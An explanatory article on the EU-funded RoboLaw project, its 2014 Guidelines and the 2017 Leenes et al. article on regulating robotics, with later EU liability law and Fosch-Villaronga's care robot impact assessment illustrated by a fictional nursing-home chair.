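# Eduard Fosch-Villaronga and the RoboLaw guidelines on regulating robotics

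## The RoboLaw project, the 2017 article and its authors

RoboLaw was a research project on how European law should deal with robots. It ran from 2012 to 2014, with funding largely from the European Union, and its final product was a book-length set of recommendations to European policymakers, the "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics" of September 2014 (the 2014 Guidelines). In 2017, six of the project's researchers published its main conclusions as an article in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*. Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, a legal scholar who works on robots in healthcare, has written at length on problems that RoboLaw raised, but he is not one of the six.

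The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa led the project, with Tilburg University in the Netherlands, the University of Reading in England and Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich as partners. RoboLaw's page *Other members of consortium* describes part of the division of labour. Pisa had both lawyers and robotics engineers and coordinated the guidelines. Tilburg mapped the existing law and some of the ethics, and Reading studied technologies that raise human abilities above the norm. The budget was €1.9 million, of which the European Commission paid €1.4 million, according to a report from *The Economist* reproduced in Siegel's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). The Commission's share came from its Seventh Framework Programme for research, under grant 289092.

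The RoboLaw team asked whether existing legal frameworks are adequate and workable now that robots are spreading, and how robotics affects the norms, values and social processes that people care about. Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017) repeat both questions at the start of *Regulatory challenges of robotics* and add that no earlier project devoted entirely to law and robotics had received money from the Commission's research programmes.

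The researchers surveyed existing law before making recommendations. Their final report to the Commission, CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, covers five areas. They found no rules written specifically for robots in the countries they examined, so they asked how general law would apply. Some of it applied with little difficulty. Patents, trade marks and copyright protect a robot much as they protect any other invention, although the law was unclear on works that a robot itself produces. Owners could usually meet their data protection duties.

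Safety law fitted less well, because rules for industrial robots assume a controlled factory floor and trained workers, while a service robot moves around a home, a hospital or a street among people who often have no training. Liability was harder still. A robot cannot be liable, and a person it injures may struggle to trace the harm to a manufacturer, owner or user when hardware, self-learning software, sensors and surroundings all contributed. The fifth area was making contracts. No country in the survey gave robots legal personality, and the law treated them as tools for which a human was responsible.

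The consortium released the 2014 Guidelines on 22 September 2014 and presented them two days later at a workshop of the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. They run to more than two hundred pages, according to *RoboLaw* (2015), a note by the French law firm Lexing. Mady Delvaux-Stehres, who later drafted the Parliament's report on civil law rules for robotics, told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that she had learned of RoboLaw at a workshop that autumn and that its results "laid the cornerstone of our work". She may have been being gracious to the researchers, but few people were better placed to know where the report came from.

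### Four kinds of robot instead of one law

Despite its name, RoboLaw did not propose a law of robots. Andrea Bertolini, a private lawyer at Sant'Anna, explained why in *RoboLaw* (2014), an article for the robotics news site Robohub. He wrote that "robot" is a word from science fiction that neither engineers nor lawyers use as a technical term, and that it covers artificial limbs, driverless cars, vacuum cleaners and pieces of software. He and Erica Palmerini, the project's scientific coordinator, made the same case to the Parliament in a paper for the September workshop, published in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014). They argued that the differences between robots often matter more than the similarities, so lawmakers should take them case by case.

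The Guidelines therefore study four applications: driverless vehicles, robotic prostheses and exoskeletons (powered frames that a person wears), surgical robots, and robot companions. The team chose them for their novelty, relevance and likely effect on society. Bertolini acknowledged that the team also considered what its own engineers knew, so the choice was partly one of convenience. Three of the four cases come from healthcare, and the team left out drones and military robots. Bertolini maintained that the method would work for any robotic device, which may well be right, but the project tried it only on these four.

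Each chapter begins with engineers describing how the device works and what hinders its development. A discussion of the ethical issues follows, with some considerations for policy. The legal analysis then covers which rules already apply, what they encourage people to do, and whether a different rule would do better. The chapter closes with recommendations that a legislator could turn into rules for that one kind of machine.

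Bertolini called the thinking behind the legal step a functional perspective. In his view, some existing law applies to every new robot. If someone invented a time machine tomorrow and the first traveller failed to come back, for example, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors, and a judge would have to decide the case under some existing rule. A legislator who does nothing is therefore choosing to leave the effects of the old rules in place.

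Bertolini also did not think a robot needs new law merely because it works without supervision or learns, since it is still a product that people use. He thought a device's technical features, its market and the fundamental rights at stake could together justify special treatment. His example is the robotic prosthesis. Research is expensive and buyers are few, at least at first. If the manufacturer must also pay for all the damage the limb causes, regardless of fault, it may decide not to make it, and amputees would lose a device that would have improved their lives.

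The four studies reach different answers, as an Italian legal commentary, *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (2015), shows. With driverless cars, the difficulty begins in the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect. Nobody had the data to say how safe to expect a driverless car to be. The Guidelines offered two possible standards: the car is defective if it has an accident that any ordinary driver would have avoided or, more strictly, one that the best driver would have avoided. They also recommended replacing the manufacturer's strict liability with insurance. Under one version, a victim would have to prove only that the driverless vehicle was involved.

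For prostheses, the Guidelines preferred a compensation fund that would pay victims without proof of a defect. The manufacturer, and perhaps governments, would contribute to it. A surgical robot leaves the surgeon in control, and the recommendations for these robots deal mostly with people and institutions. The Guidelines proposed compulsory training, a European qualification for surgeons who use the robots, and easier access to the data the machine records during an operation. An injured patient would sue the surgeon or the hospital, and only the hospital could then bring a claim against the manufacturer.

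The boldest suggestion concerned robot companions. Bertolini and Palmerini told the Parliament that lawmakers might even recognise one as a legal person, as they do a company. This seems slightly at odds with Bertolini's insistence that a robot is an object with no rights. The two views are presumably compatible because a company's legal personality is also a practical arrangement, and doesn't imply that the company has a mind.

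### The 2017 article and who wrote it

The 2017 article draws on the same research as the Guidelines. The Guidelines give each machine its own chapter, whereas Leenes and colleagues organise their forty-four pages around four dilemmas that regulators face with many kinds of robot, and then offer guidance on handling them. They describe the article as the main conclusions of the project, building on the Guidelines. They also discuss a 2016 draft of new EU rules on medical devices and the Parliament's robotics report of January 2017, both of which appeared after the Guidelines.

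The six authors are Ronald Leenes, Erica Palmerini, Bert-Jaap Koops, Andrea Bertolini, Pericle Salvini and Federica Lucivero. At the time, Leenes and Koops were professors at Tilburg, where Leenes directed the institute for law, technology and society. Palmerini and Bertolini worked in law at Sant'Anna, and Salvini worked in its robotics institute. Lucivero was a research fellow at King's College London. None of them gave Reading or Munich as an affiliation.

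Fosch-Villaronga is not an author of the article. Leenes and colleagues cite him once, in a footnote on impact assessments.

Fosch-Villaronga took his doctorate in 2017, in a joint European programme coordinated by the University of Bologna. His thesis, *Towards a Legal and Ethical Framework for Personal Care Robots* (Fosch Villaronga, 2017), is about service robots that help people directly by carrying them, supporting their movements or doing tasks for them. In it, he treats RoboLaw as the work of other scholars, one of the few groups that had discussed law and robotics at all, and separates his own subject, assistive technology, from the project's interest in "bio-robotics". His Leiden University staff page, *Eduard Fosch Villaronga*, lists him as associate professor and director of research at eLaw, the university's centre for law and digital technologies. The 2017 article is not in the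 page's list of his publications.

The article's byline does not show who wrote the 2014 Guidelines, an earlier and much longer document. Fosch Villaronga's thesis cites the Guidelines as a deliverable of the RoboLaw project, in the same way it cites any outside source, which is indirect evidence that he did not contribute to them. Only the Guidelines' own list of contributors could confirm whether he did.

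### What counts as a robot, and what counts as regulation

In 2014 Bertolini had seen no purpose in an all-encompassing definition of "robot", and the Guidelines sorted robots into a scheme of six categories, the last of them for features that did not fit elsewhere. Leenes and colleagues keep five, which they call dimensions:

- nature: the material in which the robot exists, which may be physical or virtual;
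- autonomy: how far it is independent of outside human control;
- task: the application or service it provides;
- operative environment: where people use it;
- human-robot interaction: the relationship it has with human beings.

A robot can sit anywhere along each of these dimensions. The da Vinci surgical robot is a physical machine with almost no autonomy. It operates on patients in a hospital theatre, and a surgeon directs its every movement. A companion robot for an elderly person might also be a physical machine but differ on the other four dimensions. The dimensions help to classify robots, but, as the authors acknowledge, they do not distinguish robots from other things.

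The 2017 article goes further than the project had in 2014 and proposes a trait common to all robots. The authors argue that this trait is programmability: a robot is a thing that can execute a program to carry out a specific task. They reject autonomy because surgical robots lack it, a physical body because some robots are only software, and a human shape because factory robots don't have one. The da Vinci surgical robot meets their definition because it needs software even to follow the surgeon's movements faithfully, while a knife does what the hand does.

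By this test a traffic light is a robot, and so is a driverless car. The light changes colour at set intervals. The car perceives its surroundings, processes data, makes decisions and moves. Yet a computer executing instructions controls both, and the authors conclude that the two differ in complexity and not in type. (South Africans, they note with some pleasure, already call a traffic light a robot.)

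The programmability test may be far too broad, since a modern washing machine and an office printer both pass it. Neil Richards and William Smart, whose definition the authors discuss, define a robot more narrowly as a constructed system that is not alive but displays both physical and mental agency, at least to an observer. That would exclude pure software and probably most traffic lights. A legislator fixing the scope of a statute would probably find either definition hard to use. The breadth of the programmability test matters little in the article, though, because the authors attach no legal consequence to it. They call it a tentative answer and conclude that no single set of rules could suit everything it covers.

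Leenes and colleagues define regulation as the intentional attempt to influence the behaviour of people, or of other entities with the legal capacity to act. Robots have no such capacity, so the targets are the people who design, build or work with them. For that reason, they prefer the phrase "robotics regulation" to "regulating robots". If a rule requires delivery robots to stop at kerbs, the manufacturer or the operator has to comply. Leenes and colleagues acknowledge that robots might acquire legal capacity in the longer term, and that regulators already influence robots indirectly through rules on their design.

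The authors use four ways of influencing behavior that the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig set out in a 1999 article on internet law: law, social norms, the market, and architecture, by which he meant technology itself. Others usually call the last one code. The four are known as modalities of regulation. Each could help protect the privacy of people who visit a home where a care robot has a camera. A statute can forbid the robot to record visitors without their consent. Visitors can make it plain that they find the recording rude, and the owner may switch the camera off out of embarrassment. Insurers can charge more for a model that stores footage. The manufacturer can build the robot to blur every face automatically, so that the protection doesn't depend on anyone choosing to obey.

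The modalities also mix. Law often underlies the other three, for example by setting the terms on which companies compete or supporting an existing social norm. Leenes and colleagues think none of the four is ideally suited to robotics. They pair each modality with one dilemma but warn that no dilemma is confined to a single modality.

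## Four dilemmas in regulating robots

### Law and the surgical robot

A legislator who writes a rule for one particular machine will probably have to rewrite it when the machine changes. The usual advice is to write technology-neutral rules, which regulate the harm rather than the technology, so that they still apply when the technology changes. But a rule general enough to last may be too vague for a manufacturer to know what it requires. Legislating too early can block useful research, but waiting may also keep companies out of a field because nobody knows what the law is.

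Leenes and colleagues dispute that the law always lags behind technology. They think people often say this without checking the current state of the law or the technology. Liability law has coped with many earlier inventions, and they point to the UK Department for Transport's view that highly automated cars are not very different from cars with anti-lock brakes or adaptive cruise control.

Their main example of a real gap in the law is the da Vinci surgical robot. The surgeon sits at a console, and a computer filters out hand tremor, scales the movements and passes them to four mechanical arms, three holding instruments and one holding a camera. European law at the time classed the robot as a Class IIb medical device, under the same 1993 directive that covered scissors and scalpels. The directive governed the device's design and construction, but not the person using it. Surgeons needed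 no special qualification, although they had to interpret a 3D image, control arms with seven degrees of freedom, and work without the sense of touch that helps a surgeon tell a tumour from healthy tissue.

In the United States, several claimants sued the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, for giving surgeons too little training. The authors treat these cases cautiously, since Americans bring many medical lawsuits and these may not be unusual. They still lean towards the compulsory training the Guidelines proposed, because the threat of a malpractice claim does little to help a patient who has already died. Surgeons interviewed for the project agreed. This would be a fairly modest rule for one technology. A broader law on devices would not have closed the gap, because the gap was in the surgeons' training.

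Robotic prostheses are a harder problem because they blur the line between therapy and enhancement. Policy in Europe and the United States tends to permit restoring a lost ability and to be warier of adding a new one. For example, a doctor may prescribe Ritalin to a child with an attention disorder, but many people object to a healthy student taking it before an exam. With prostheses, the motor in an artificial arm can be stronger than the muscle it replaces, and nobody has a definition of normal health firm enough to show where repair ends. Koops argues that people's answers tend to depend on the metaphor they choose. Those who picture therapy and enhancement as two territories look for a border, those who picture a slippery slope want to stay off it, and those who talk of lifestyle choices see little for a regulator to do.

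The authors suggest avoiding this problem by using the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which judges people's well-being by what they are actually able to do and be. A regulator would ask whether the arm widens its wearer's real choices, and would not need to decide whether the wearer was ill. This seems a better question for deciding which devices to support, though it would be less useful to a sports federation.

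Prostheses also blur the distinction between persons and things. Neil Harbisson, who cannot see colour, has an antenna in his skull that turns colours into sounds, including colours humans cannot see. The antenna was an object before the operation, but the authors argue that, once implanted, it may deserve the same constitutional protection as the rest of his body. An office would then be unable to make him remove it at the door, except perhaps for safety, and police who wanted data from it would have to respect the limits on searching a person. Legislators first have to decide what they want the protection of the body to achieve, because more neutral wording will not settle such cases. The authors leave that decision to them.

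### The market and the cost of liability

Liability law compensates people injured by a new technology, but the fear of having to pay may stop a company from developing it. The authors want to know which effect is stronger for a given robot and whether a different rule would do better.

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the manufacturer was careless, whereas strict liability makes the manufacturer pay even if it was careful. The EU's 1985 product liability directive is a weaker form of strict liability, because the victim need not prove carelessness but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. In theory, manufacturers who know they will pay for accidents should spend more on preventing them, and victims should find it easier to get compensation.

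Leenes and colleagues doubt that strict liability makes robots safer, citing a standard argument in the economics of law. Suppose a better sensor adds €100 to the cost of an artificial hand and prevents injuries that would cost €300 on average. A manufacturer liable only for carelessness will fit the sensor, because a court would probably consider it careless to leave it out. A strictly liable manufacturer will also fit it, because doing so saves €200. If a second sensor costs €500 and prevents only €200 of injuries, neither manufacturer will fit it. Strict liability makes the manufacturer pay for those injuries, usually through an insurer, but doesn't make the hand safer. This holds only if a court can tell which precautions were worth taking, and with a new kind of robot, the manufacturer may be the only one who knows.

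The authors add that researchers in the United States found no effect of product liability on product safety, and they suspect that a company's reputation matters more.

But manufacturers may find the cost hard to bear. If the grip of a prosthetic hand suddenly opens, the wearer may drop a glass or, while driving, cause a crash that kills several people. The manufacturer can't predict which will happen, because people use a hand for nearly everything, so it faces a potential bill with no clear upper limit. An industrial robot that welds one part of a car door poses no such problem. A driverless car has a narrower task than a hand, but it has to cope with other vehicles, road rules and pedestrians who ignore those rules. The authors think strict liability could discourage manufacturers until the technology is good enough for them to trust it.

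They support this with evidence from American aviation. They say lawsuits almost wiped out the industry before Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which barred most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than eighteen years old. Accidents then fell. Citing a 2012 study by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, the authors attribute the fall to users taking more care, and infer that manufacturers had not cut safety spending.

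That inference is shaky, because accidents could have fallen even while manufacturers spent less if pilots and owners became more careful. The Act also protected the makers of old aircraft, which is different from protecting the makers of a machine that nobody has sold before. The authors observe that people in many European countries rarely sue under the 1985 directive, so it probably worries manufacturers there less than American law did. They also report that Volvo's chief executive promised in October 2015 to accept full liability whenever one of the company's cars was driving itself, and that other carmakers followed. These promises committed the companies to little while the cars were not yet on sale, but they don't suggest that the companies were very afraid of liability.

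The Guidelines propose separating safety from compensation. Regulators would set demanding technical standards that robots must meet before sale, so manufacturers would know in advance how much to spend on safety. Bertolini and Palmerini, in their paper for Heusel and colleagues, wanted these standards to be narrow and frequently adjusted. Compensation rules would then only need to share the cost, without punishing anyone. The proposed insurance for driverless cars and fund for prostheses both fit this plan. The Guidelines also suggest considering a full exemption from liability for makers of prostheses, but would reserve such treatment for robots that society particularly wants.

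They also warn that very strict rules could drive development abroad. Europeans might later buy the same robots anyway, built to somebody else's standards.

Much of this is sound even if the fear of lawsuits is exaggerated, because a person injured by a prosthetic hand needs money whether or not the manufacturer could have prevented the accident. The standards are the weak point, since whoever writes them has to foresee how the hand might fail, which the manufacturer supposedly cannot do.

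### EU liability law since 2017

The European Parliament adopted its resolution on civil law rules for robotics in February 2017, shortly before the article appeared. It called for strict or risk-based liability, compulsory insurance and compensation schemes, according to CADE Project's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. It also asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, an idea close to RoboLaw's suggestion about robot companions. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission has never proposed electronic personhood or a liability law specifically for robots.

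The EU did pass a new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which replaces the 1985 one. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Manufacturers remain liable for defective products regardless of fault, and software, including AI, now counts as a product. Under the new procedures described in the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts can order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. They can also presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit or remove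 this defence.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and several countries will be late in adopting them. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as the three countries that had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

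On the liability of the prosthetic hand's manufacturer, the EU has moved in roughly the opposite direction from RoboLaw. The directive neither exempts prostheses nor creates a compensation fund. An injured person still has to sue over a defect, but now has a better chance of proving it. The defence for undiscoverable defects gives the manufacturer some protection, but it can leave the victim without compensation.

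In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive on adapting non-contractual civil*, it would mainly have made proof easier for claimants, let courts order AI providers to produce evidence, and created a presumption of causation under certain conditions. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments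 of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

Some critics had wanted the proposal to go further. In September 2024, the Parliament's own research service recommended widening it and adding strict liability (Agence Europe, *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*).

Bertolini, who co-wrote the 2017 article, now advocates strict liability. In a study for the Parliament, Bertolini (2020) proposed that whoever is best able to control and manage a technology's risk should be strictly liable for it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2025) recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with the victim claiming from a single operator, defined as whoever controls the system and profits from its use. The operator would buy insurance, raise its prices to cover the cost, and recover money from other companies in the supply chain where appropriate.

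This is a smaller change of position than it looks. Bertolini still finds no evidence that product liability makes companies invest more in safety, and still wants liability law to concentrate on compensation. The 2017 argument was against making manufacturers carry a large and uncertain risk. Under his proposal, the operator would pay without any dispute over defects or fault, and he thinks the uncertainty of such disputes is what discourages companies from developing new technology and customers from using it.

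Whether he is right probably depends on the company. A carmaker can handle a large bill if the amount is predictable. A small manufacturer of artificial hands might predict the bill and still be unable to pay it, which was the original reason for a fund. It is also unclear who the operator of a prosthetic hand would be, since the wearer controls it and the manufacturer profits from it.

Bertolini's study compared four options for the AI Liability Directive. He ranked strict liability first and a specific fault-based rule for high-risk systems second. He thought withdrawing the directive would be bad, because each country would make its own rules, but better than passing it unchanged. The Parliament published the study on 24 July 2025. The withdrawal notice refers to a Commission meeting of 16 July, so his advice probably came too late to affect the decision.

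### Social norms and the fear of losing control

Many people dislike the idea of a robot nursing them or driving their car, but governments may want such robots for safety or efficiency. A regulator can follow public opinion or try to change it, as governments did with campaigns for seat belts. Leenes and colleagues trace part of the unease to films and novels in which machines turn on their makers. They also contrast the West with Japan, where the Shinto belief that objects have spirits supposedly makes people fonder of robots. They cite only a magazine article and a workshop paper for this contrast, which is weak support for such a broad claim about two cultures.

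Their discussion of autonomy is more useful. They distinguish between freedom from interference and the ability to make a meaningful choice. A care robot can reduce the first while increasing the second. A robot that watches an elderly woman at home and switches off the cooker she has forgotten interferes with her, and one that kept her indoors because the street is dangerous would come close to imprisoning her. But monitoring may also let her live alone, go out more and make mistakes, because help will come if something goes wrong.

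The authors' best evidence that a compromise is possible comes from a smart home for a man with dementia. The designers consulted people and adapted the system to him. The cooker and taps switched off automatically after a while, but he could override them. This is a single case, and he was evidently still able to use the override. Someone with more advanced dementia might not be, and the conflict between safety and freedom would then remain.

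Driverless cars benefit some people and disadvantage others. Car advertisements sell the open road and the pleasure of driving, but a driverless car turns its owner into a passenger. For people who are blind or too old to drive, the same car offers new freedom. Public money was already going into these cars in the hope of reducing accidents and congestion. The authors warn that safety and fuel savings alone will not win over people who love driving, just as pollution and road deaths have not persuaded them to give up their cars.

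They advise finding out which values are at stake, discussing them with the people affected, and "where relevant" changing attitudes that rest on confusion. The last step needs more caution than they give it. A government that has invested in driverless cars has a motive to judge its opponents confused, and they offer no test for telling a confused objection from a reasonable one. People's attitudes will also shift as they get used to the robots, so a survey taken before anyone owns one may be a poor guide.

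### Code and its limits

The override on the cooker is an example of regulation through code, or techno-regulation, which means building a rule into a device so that breaking it is hard or impossible. A turnstile as tall as a person, for example, enforces the rule against entering the metro without a ticket, whereas a law relies on people deciding to obey. Rules built into devices are usually very effective, but the authors worry about whether they are legitimate.

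Part of the answer depends on who made the rule. The film industry built region codes into DVD players to divide up its markets, and no parliament had voted for them. Traffic rules built into a driverless car have more legitimacy because a legislature made them. But people also need to be able to find out what the rules are, and a robot is unlikely to come with a full list of what it will prevent them from doing. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword has a deeper objection, which the authors take seriously. He argues that morality involves doing the right thing for the right reason, and that people can't make that choice if they are unable to do wrong.

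Privacy in care robots raises all these problems at once. A care robot may collect health data through its sensors, store some of it in the cloud and control other devices in the house, so the patient can hardly tell where the information goes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A robot that gives out medication arguably makes such decisions all day. It is unclear whether the patient must consent to each one or only once during set-up, whether visitors must consent too, or who can consent for a person with dementia.

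Designers can build some of the protection into the robot, which can blur faces, delete data after use and restrict who sees it. The authors doubt that code can do much more, because legislators deliberately left many data protection rules open to interpretation. Programming a robot to delete a recording after 24 hours is much easier than programming it to keep only what is necessary for good care, since doctors and patients may disagree about what is necessary. The authors also fear that people will forget a rule exists once a machine enforces it invisibly, and will eventually stop caring about the reason for it.

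A robot's code may not be written in the patient's interest. An insurance company that pays for or owns the robot could program it to nudge the patient towards habits the company approves of. Relatives may also want some control.

Traffic law seems an easier case because many of its rules are exact, but a car still has to recognise which country it is in, apply that country's rules and accept changes to them. A car with driving on the right fixed permanently in its software could never enter the United Kingdom. According to the Parliament's committee report of January 2017, Asimov's laws, the fictional rules under which a robot may not harm a human being, cannot be converted into machine code. The authors reply that this cannot be true of legal rules in general, since robots that share the streets with people will have to follow them.

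Exact rules also cause problems when circumstances call for an exception. A car that can never cross a solid white line will wait indefinitely behind a broken-down van. The authors conclude that regulators should study carefully whether a built-in rule can be strict enough to work without being too rigid. A switch that turns the robot off is a poor substitute for an override, because the user then can't use the robot at all. The authors note that designers currently decide whether a person can overrule the machine.

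## Protecting rights through robot design: the care robot impact assessment

Designers need a standard for deciding whether a person can overrule a robot. Leenes and colleagues look for one in the rights that European countries already share, above all those in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They argue that regulators cannot resolve any of the four dilemmas without such a standard.

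Rights help a regulator decide which robots to prioritise. The Charter recognises the rights of elderly people, the integration of people with disabilities and a right to healthcare, so a government has a constitutional reason to encourage care robots, prostheses and surgical robots that it doesn't have for lawn-mowing robots. The proposal for special liability rules on prostheses comes from this reasoning. Rights also limit how robots may be designed, and a regulator can require manufacturers to build in safeguards for those rights from the start.

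A new robot may also reveal a gap in existing rights. For example, someone could remotely tamper with a prosthesis connected to its wearer's nerves, and legislators or judges may have to extend older legal protections of the body to cover this.

A robot can serve one right and threaten another. A care robot, for example, may support a person's independence but intrude on their privacy. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that measures against a human weakness tend to replace it with a different one. An elderly man who relies on a robot to prevent falls becomes vulnerable to the robot breaking down.

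The authors warn against expecting too much of the rights framework. Governments feel pushed to adopt new technology because they hope it will solve social problems and help the economy. Officials constantly trade rights off against one another, and aims such as security tend to override other values. The framework is seriously limited here because a regulator can use the Charter to identify what to weigh, but not to decide how much weight to give it.

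### Deciding early enough

Rights also don't determine when to act. In 1980 David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its effects to control it sensibly. By the time the effects are clear, changing it is expensive, drastic or impossible. For example, a nursing home that has rebuilt its corridors for robots and let some of its nurses go would find it hard to stop using the robots.

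Leenes and colleagues respond with responsible research and innovation, which means bringing social and ethical values, and the people affected, into the development of a technology. Social scientists and philosophers work with engineers in the laboratory, and future users have a say while the design can still change. They hope that constant reflection will replace the single moment when a regulator must decide whether to intervene. They insist that this is not self-regulation, because regulators and companies keep separate roles. The approach probably eases Collingridge's dilemma without solving it, since even a thoughtful engineer can't know what a robot will do to family life until thousands of families own one.

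Leenes and colleagues also cite Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens, who object that stakeholders have unequal power, which affects how the group defines the problem and who can respond to it. In a nursing home, the manufacturer might bring engineers and lawyers to the meeting, while a resident with dementia might not know that it was taking place. Leenes and colleagues accept that this may make the whole approach questionable in practice. They advise regulators to examine how each side frames the issue, but that does little for people who are left out of the discussion.

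Projects in this field take either a product approach or a process approach. In a product approach, researchers develop a method or a set of guidelines, usually with the important values already included, and developers apply it to their technology. In a process approach, researchers design a fair procedure, and the participants work out which values matter as they go. For example, a developer with a ready-made list might check a robot for privacy and safety, while residents who started without one might say they most want to go out in the evening. The list is easier to use and audit, but the open procedure is less likely to miss something users care about. Leenes and colleagues lean towards the process approach.

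They cite Fosch-Villaronga only once, in the passage on the product approach, after a sentence that gives risk assessment and the precautionary principle as examples of its tools. Footnote 132 presents impact assessment as a way to embed values "into the entire design process". It mentions versions for the environment, privacy and data protection, and for robots it cites his 2015 paper, *Creation of a Care Robot Impact Assessment*. They neither describe his method nor try it out. Placing it under the product approach is only half right, because the method has a fixed list of headings but also requires developers to consult users, nurses and lawyers repeatedly.

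### How the assessment works

In his thesis, Fosch Villaronga complains that RoboLaw did no field study and that its conclusions are "rather vague". The first complaint is a little unfair, because the team interviewed surgeons about the da Vinci robot. His larger point is stronger. RoboLaw examined robots case by case, but each case covered a broad type of robot, so an engineer working on a particular robot may still not know which laws apply to it.

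A 2012 European green paper on robot law had rejected starting from individual machines. It argued that this would take too long, and that lawyers might overlook some legal issues and miss what robots have in common. Fosch-Villaronga replies that nobody can know what robots have in common without first studying particular ones, and that lack of time is a poor reason to put users at risk.

Impact assessments already existed, but each dealt with a limited range of harm. A privacy impact assessment, which EU law now requires for risky uses of personal data, will not reveal that a robot might tip over. The ethicist van Wynsberghe had proposed a way of designing care values into robots that assist nurses. Fosch-Villaronga considers her work pioneering but thinks it lacks a connection to the law. He wanted one procedure for all the legal and ethical risks of a care robot, and adapted it from ISO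 31000, a general international standard on managing risk. It has four steps:

1. Context. The developer describes where people will use the robot, how the institution works and what computer network the robot depends on. An exoskeleton in a rehabilitation clinic is a medical device, for example, while one that helps factory workers lift boxes may not be.
2. Robot type and characteristics. These include the hardware and software, how closely the robot interacts with people, how autonomous it is and who is in charge of it.
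3. Risk scenarios. Developers, users and legal experts work out how this robot, in this place, might cause harm or break the law.
4. Mitigation. The developer can avoid a risk (by giving robots their own lift, for instance), reduce it with safety features, transfer it to an insurer, or accept it. The thesis deals mainly with reducing risks.

Fosch-Villaronga expects engineers to manage the first two steps easily and to need legal help with the third. He thinks they often find simpler answers than lawyers do at the fourth, such as building a drone without a camera so that it can't film the neighbours.

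A developer can begin the assessment at any stage, from the first idea to after the launch, though it is cheaper to redesign a robot before it is built. If the robot conflicts with the law, the developer can change it, try to persuade the regulator to change the law, or go ahead and risk the consequences.

Developers sort the scenarios in the third step under eight headings: safety, consumer robotics, liability, user rights, autonomy, dignity, ethics and justice. Fosch-Villaronga based this list on RoboLaw's main categories, despite his criticism of the project. The list is broader than the 2017 article, which concentrates on liability, privacy and autonomy. "Consumer robotics" covers certification and honest advertising, "user rights" is mostly about personal data, and "justice" is about who can afford the robot. Some of the headings overlap. "Autonomy", for instance, refers to both the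 robot's independence and the user's.

### A robotic chair in a nursing home

The thesis applies the method to a passenger carrier, an exoskeleton and a social robot. The passenger carrier, the i-Resyone, belongs to a fictional nursing home called Queen Charlotte. Fosch-Villaronga invented it by combining a one-person Toyota vehicle, a Panasonic bed that turns into a wheelchair, and the driverless trolleys he had seen delivering meals and laundry at a hospital in Asturias, Spain.

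The home has a main building with four floors, wide corridors and six lifts. About 210 residents can use the chairs, including some with cognitive disabilities. The chairs collect residents from their rooms for meals at seven, noon and six. Between meals, residents may take the chairs out. Nurses, technicians and managers contribute to the assessment. A nurse might know that some patients slip forward when a chair stops suddenly, and ask for a belt.

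The i-Resyone seats one person, unfolds into a bed and also works as a walking frame. It has cameras, lasers and ultrasonic sensors, and calls the lifts over a wireless network. It drives itself along fixed routes indoors, but outdoors it shares control with the user, who has two joysticks.

The risk scenarios follow a resident called Anna. In her first week she takes a chair into the street, presses some buttons and finds herself on a bed. Later the chair detects a fault and stops in front of a garage. She has no phone, and a driver inside the garage can't get out. Eventually she falls into an uncovered sewer.

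Fosch-Villaronga suggests software that blocks the bed mode away from the home, sensors that detect holes, and a way to call for help from the chair. He points out that the automatic stop meant to protect Anna has stranded her, and that a call to the nursing home does not help the driver in the garage. A general guideline on care robots would probably have covered neither problem.

Panasonic's robotic bed turns into a wheelchair, but it was certified as a "mobile servant" under ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots. This case is the basis for a scenario in which the chair breaks down and technicians discover that the manufacturer followed the safety requirements for robot butlers. Fosch-Villaronga had not seen the certification documents, but he infers from the category that the assessors did not consider whether the chair might roll over while someone was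 getting in. He proposes testing a robot that changes form against the requirements for every form it takes.

Anna then runs over a child in the garden. She blames the home, the home blames the chair, and the manufacturer replies that the warranty has expired. A recorder like an aircraft's black box would show whether Anna or the software was steering, which would help a court establish what happened. The court would still need a rule on who pays.

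The residents share the chairs, but each chair adapts to its user. The system stores the times of Anna's appointments, such as her daughter's visit at four and the hairdresser at five, and records her trips outside. The chair needs much of this data to work, but the home or the manufacturer could also use it to profile her habits. The thesis recommends explaining clearly why the data is collected, asking for consent again when the purpose changes, and letting residents transfer their settings to a new chair. Fosch-Villaronga also notes that the chair has an emergency stop for collisions but no equivalent for data collection.

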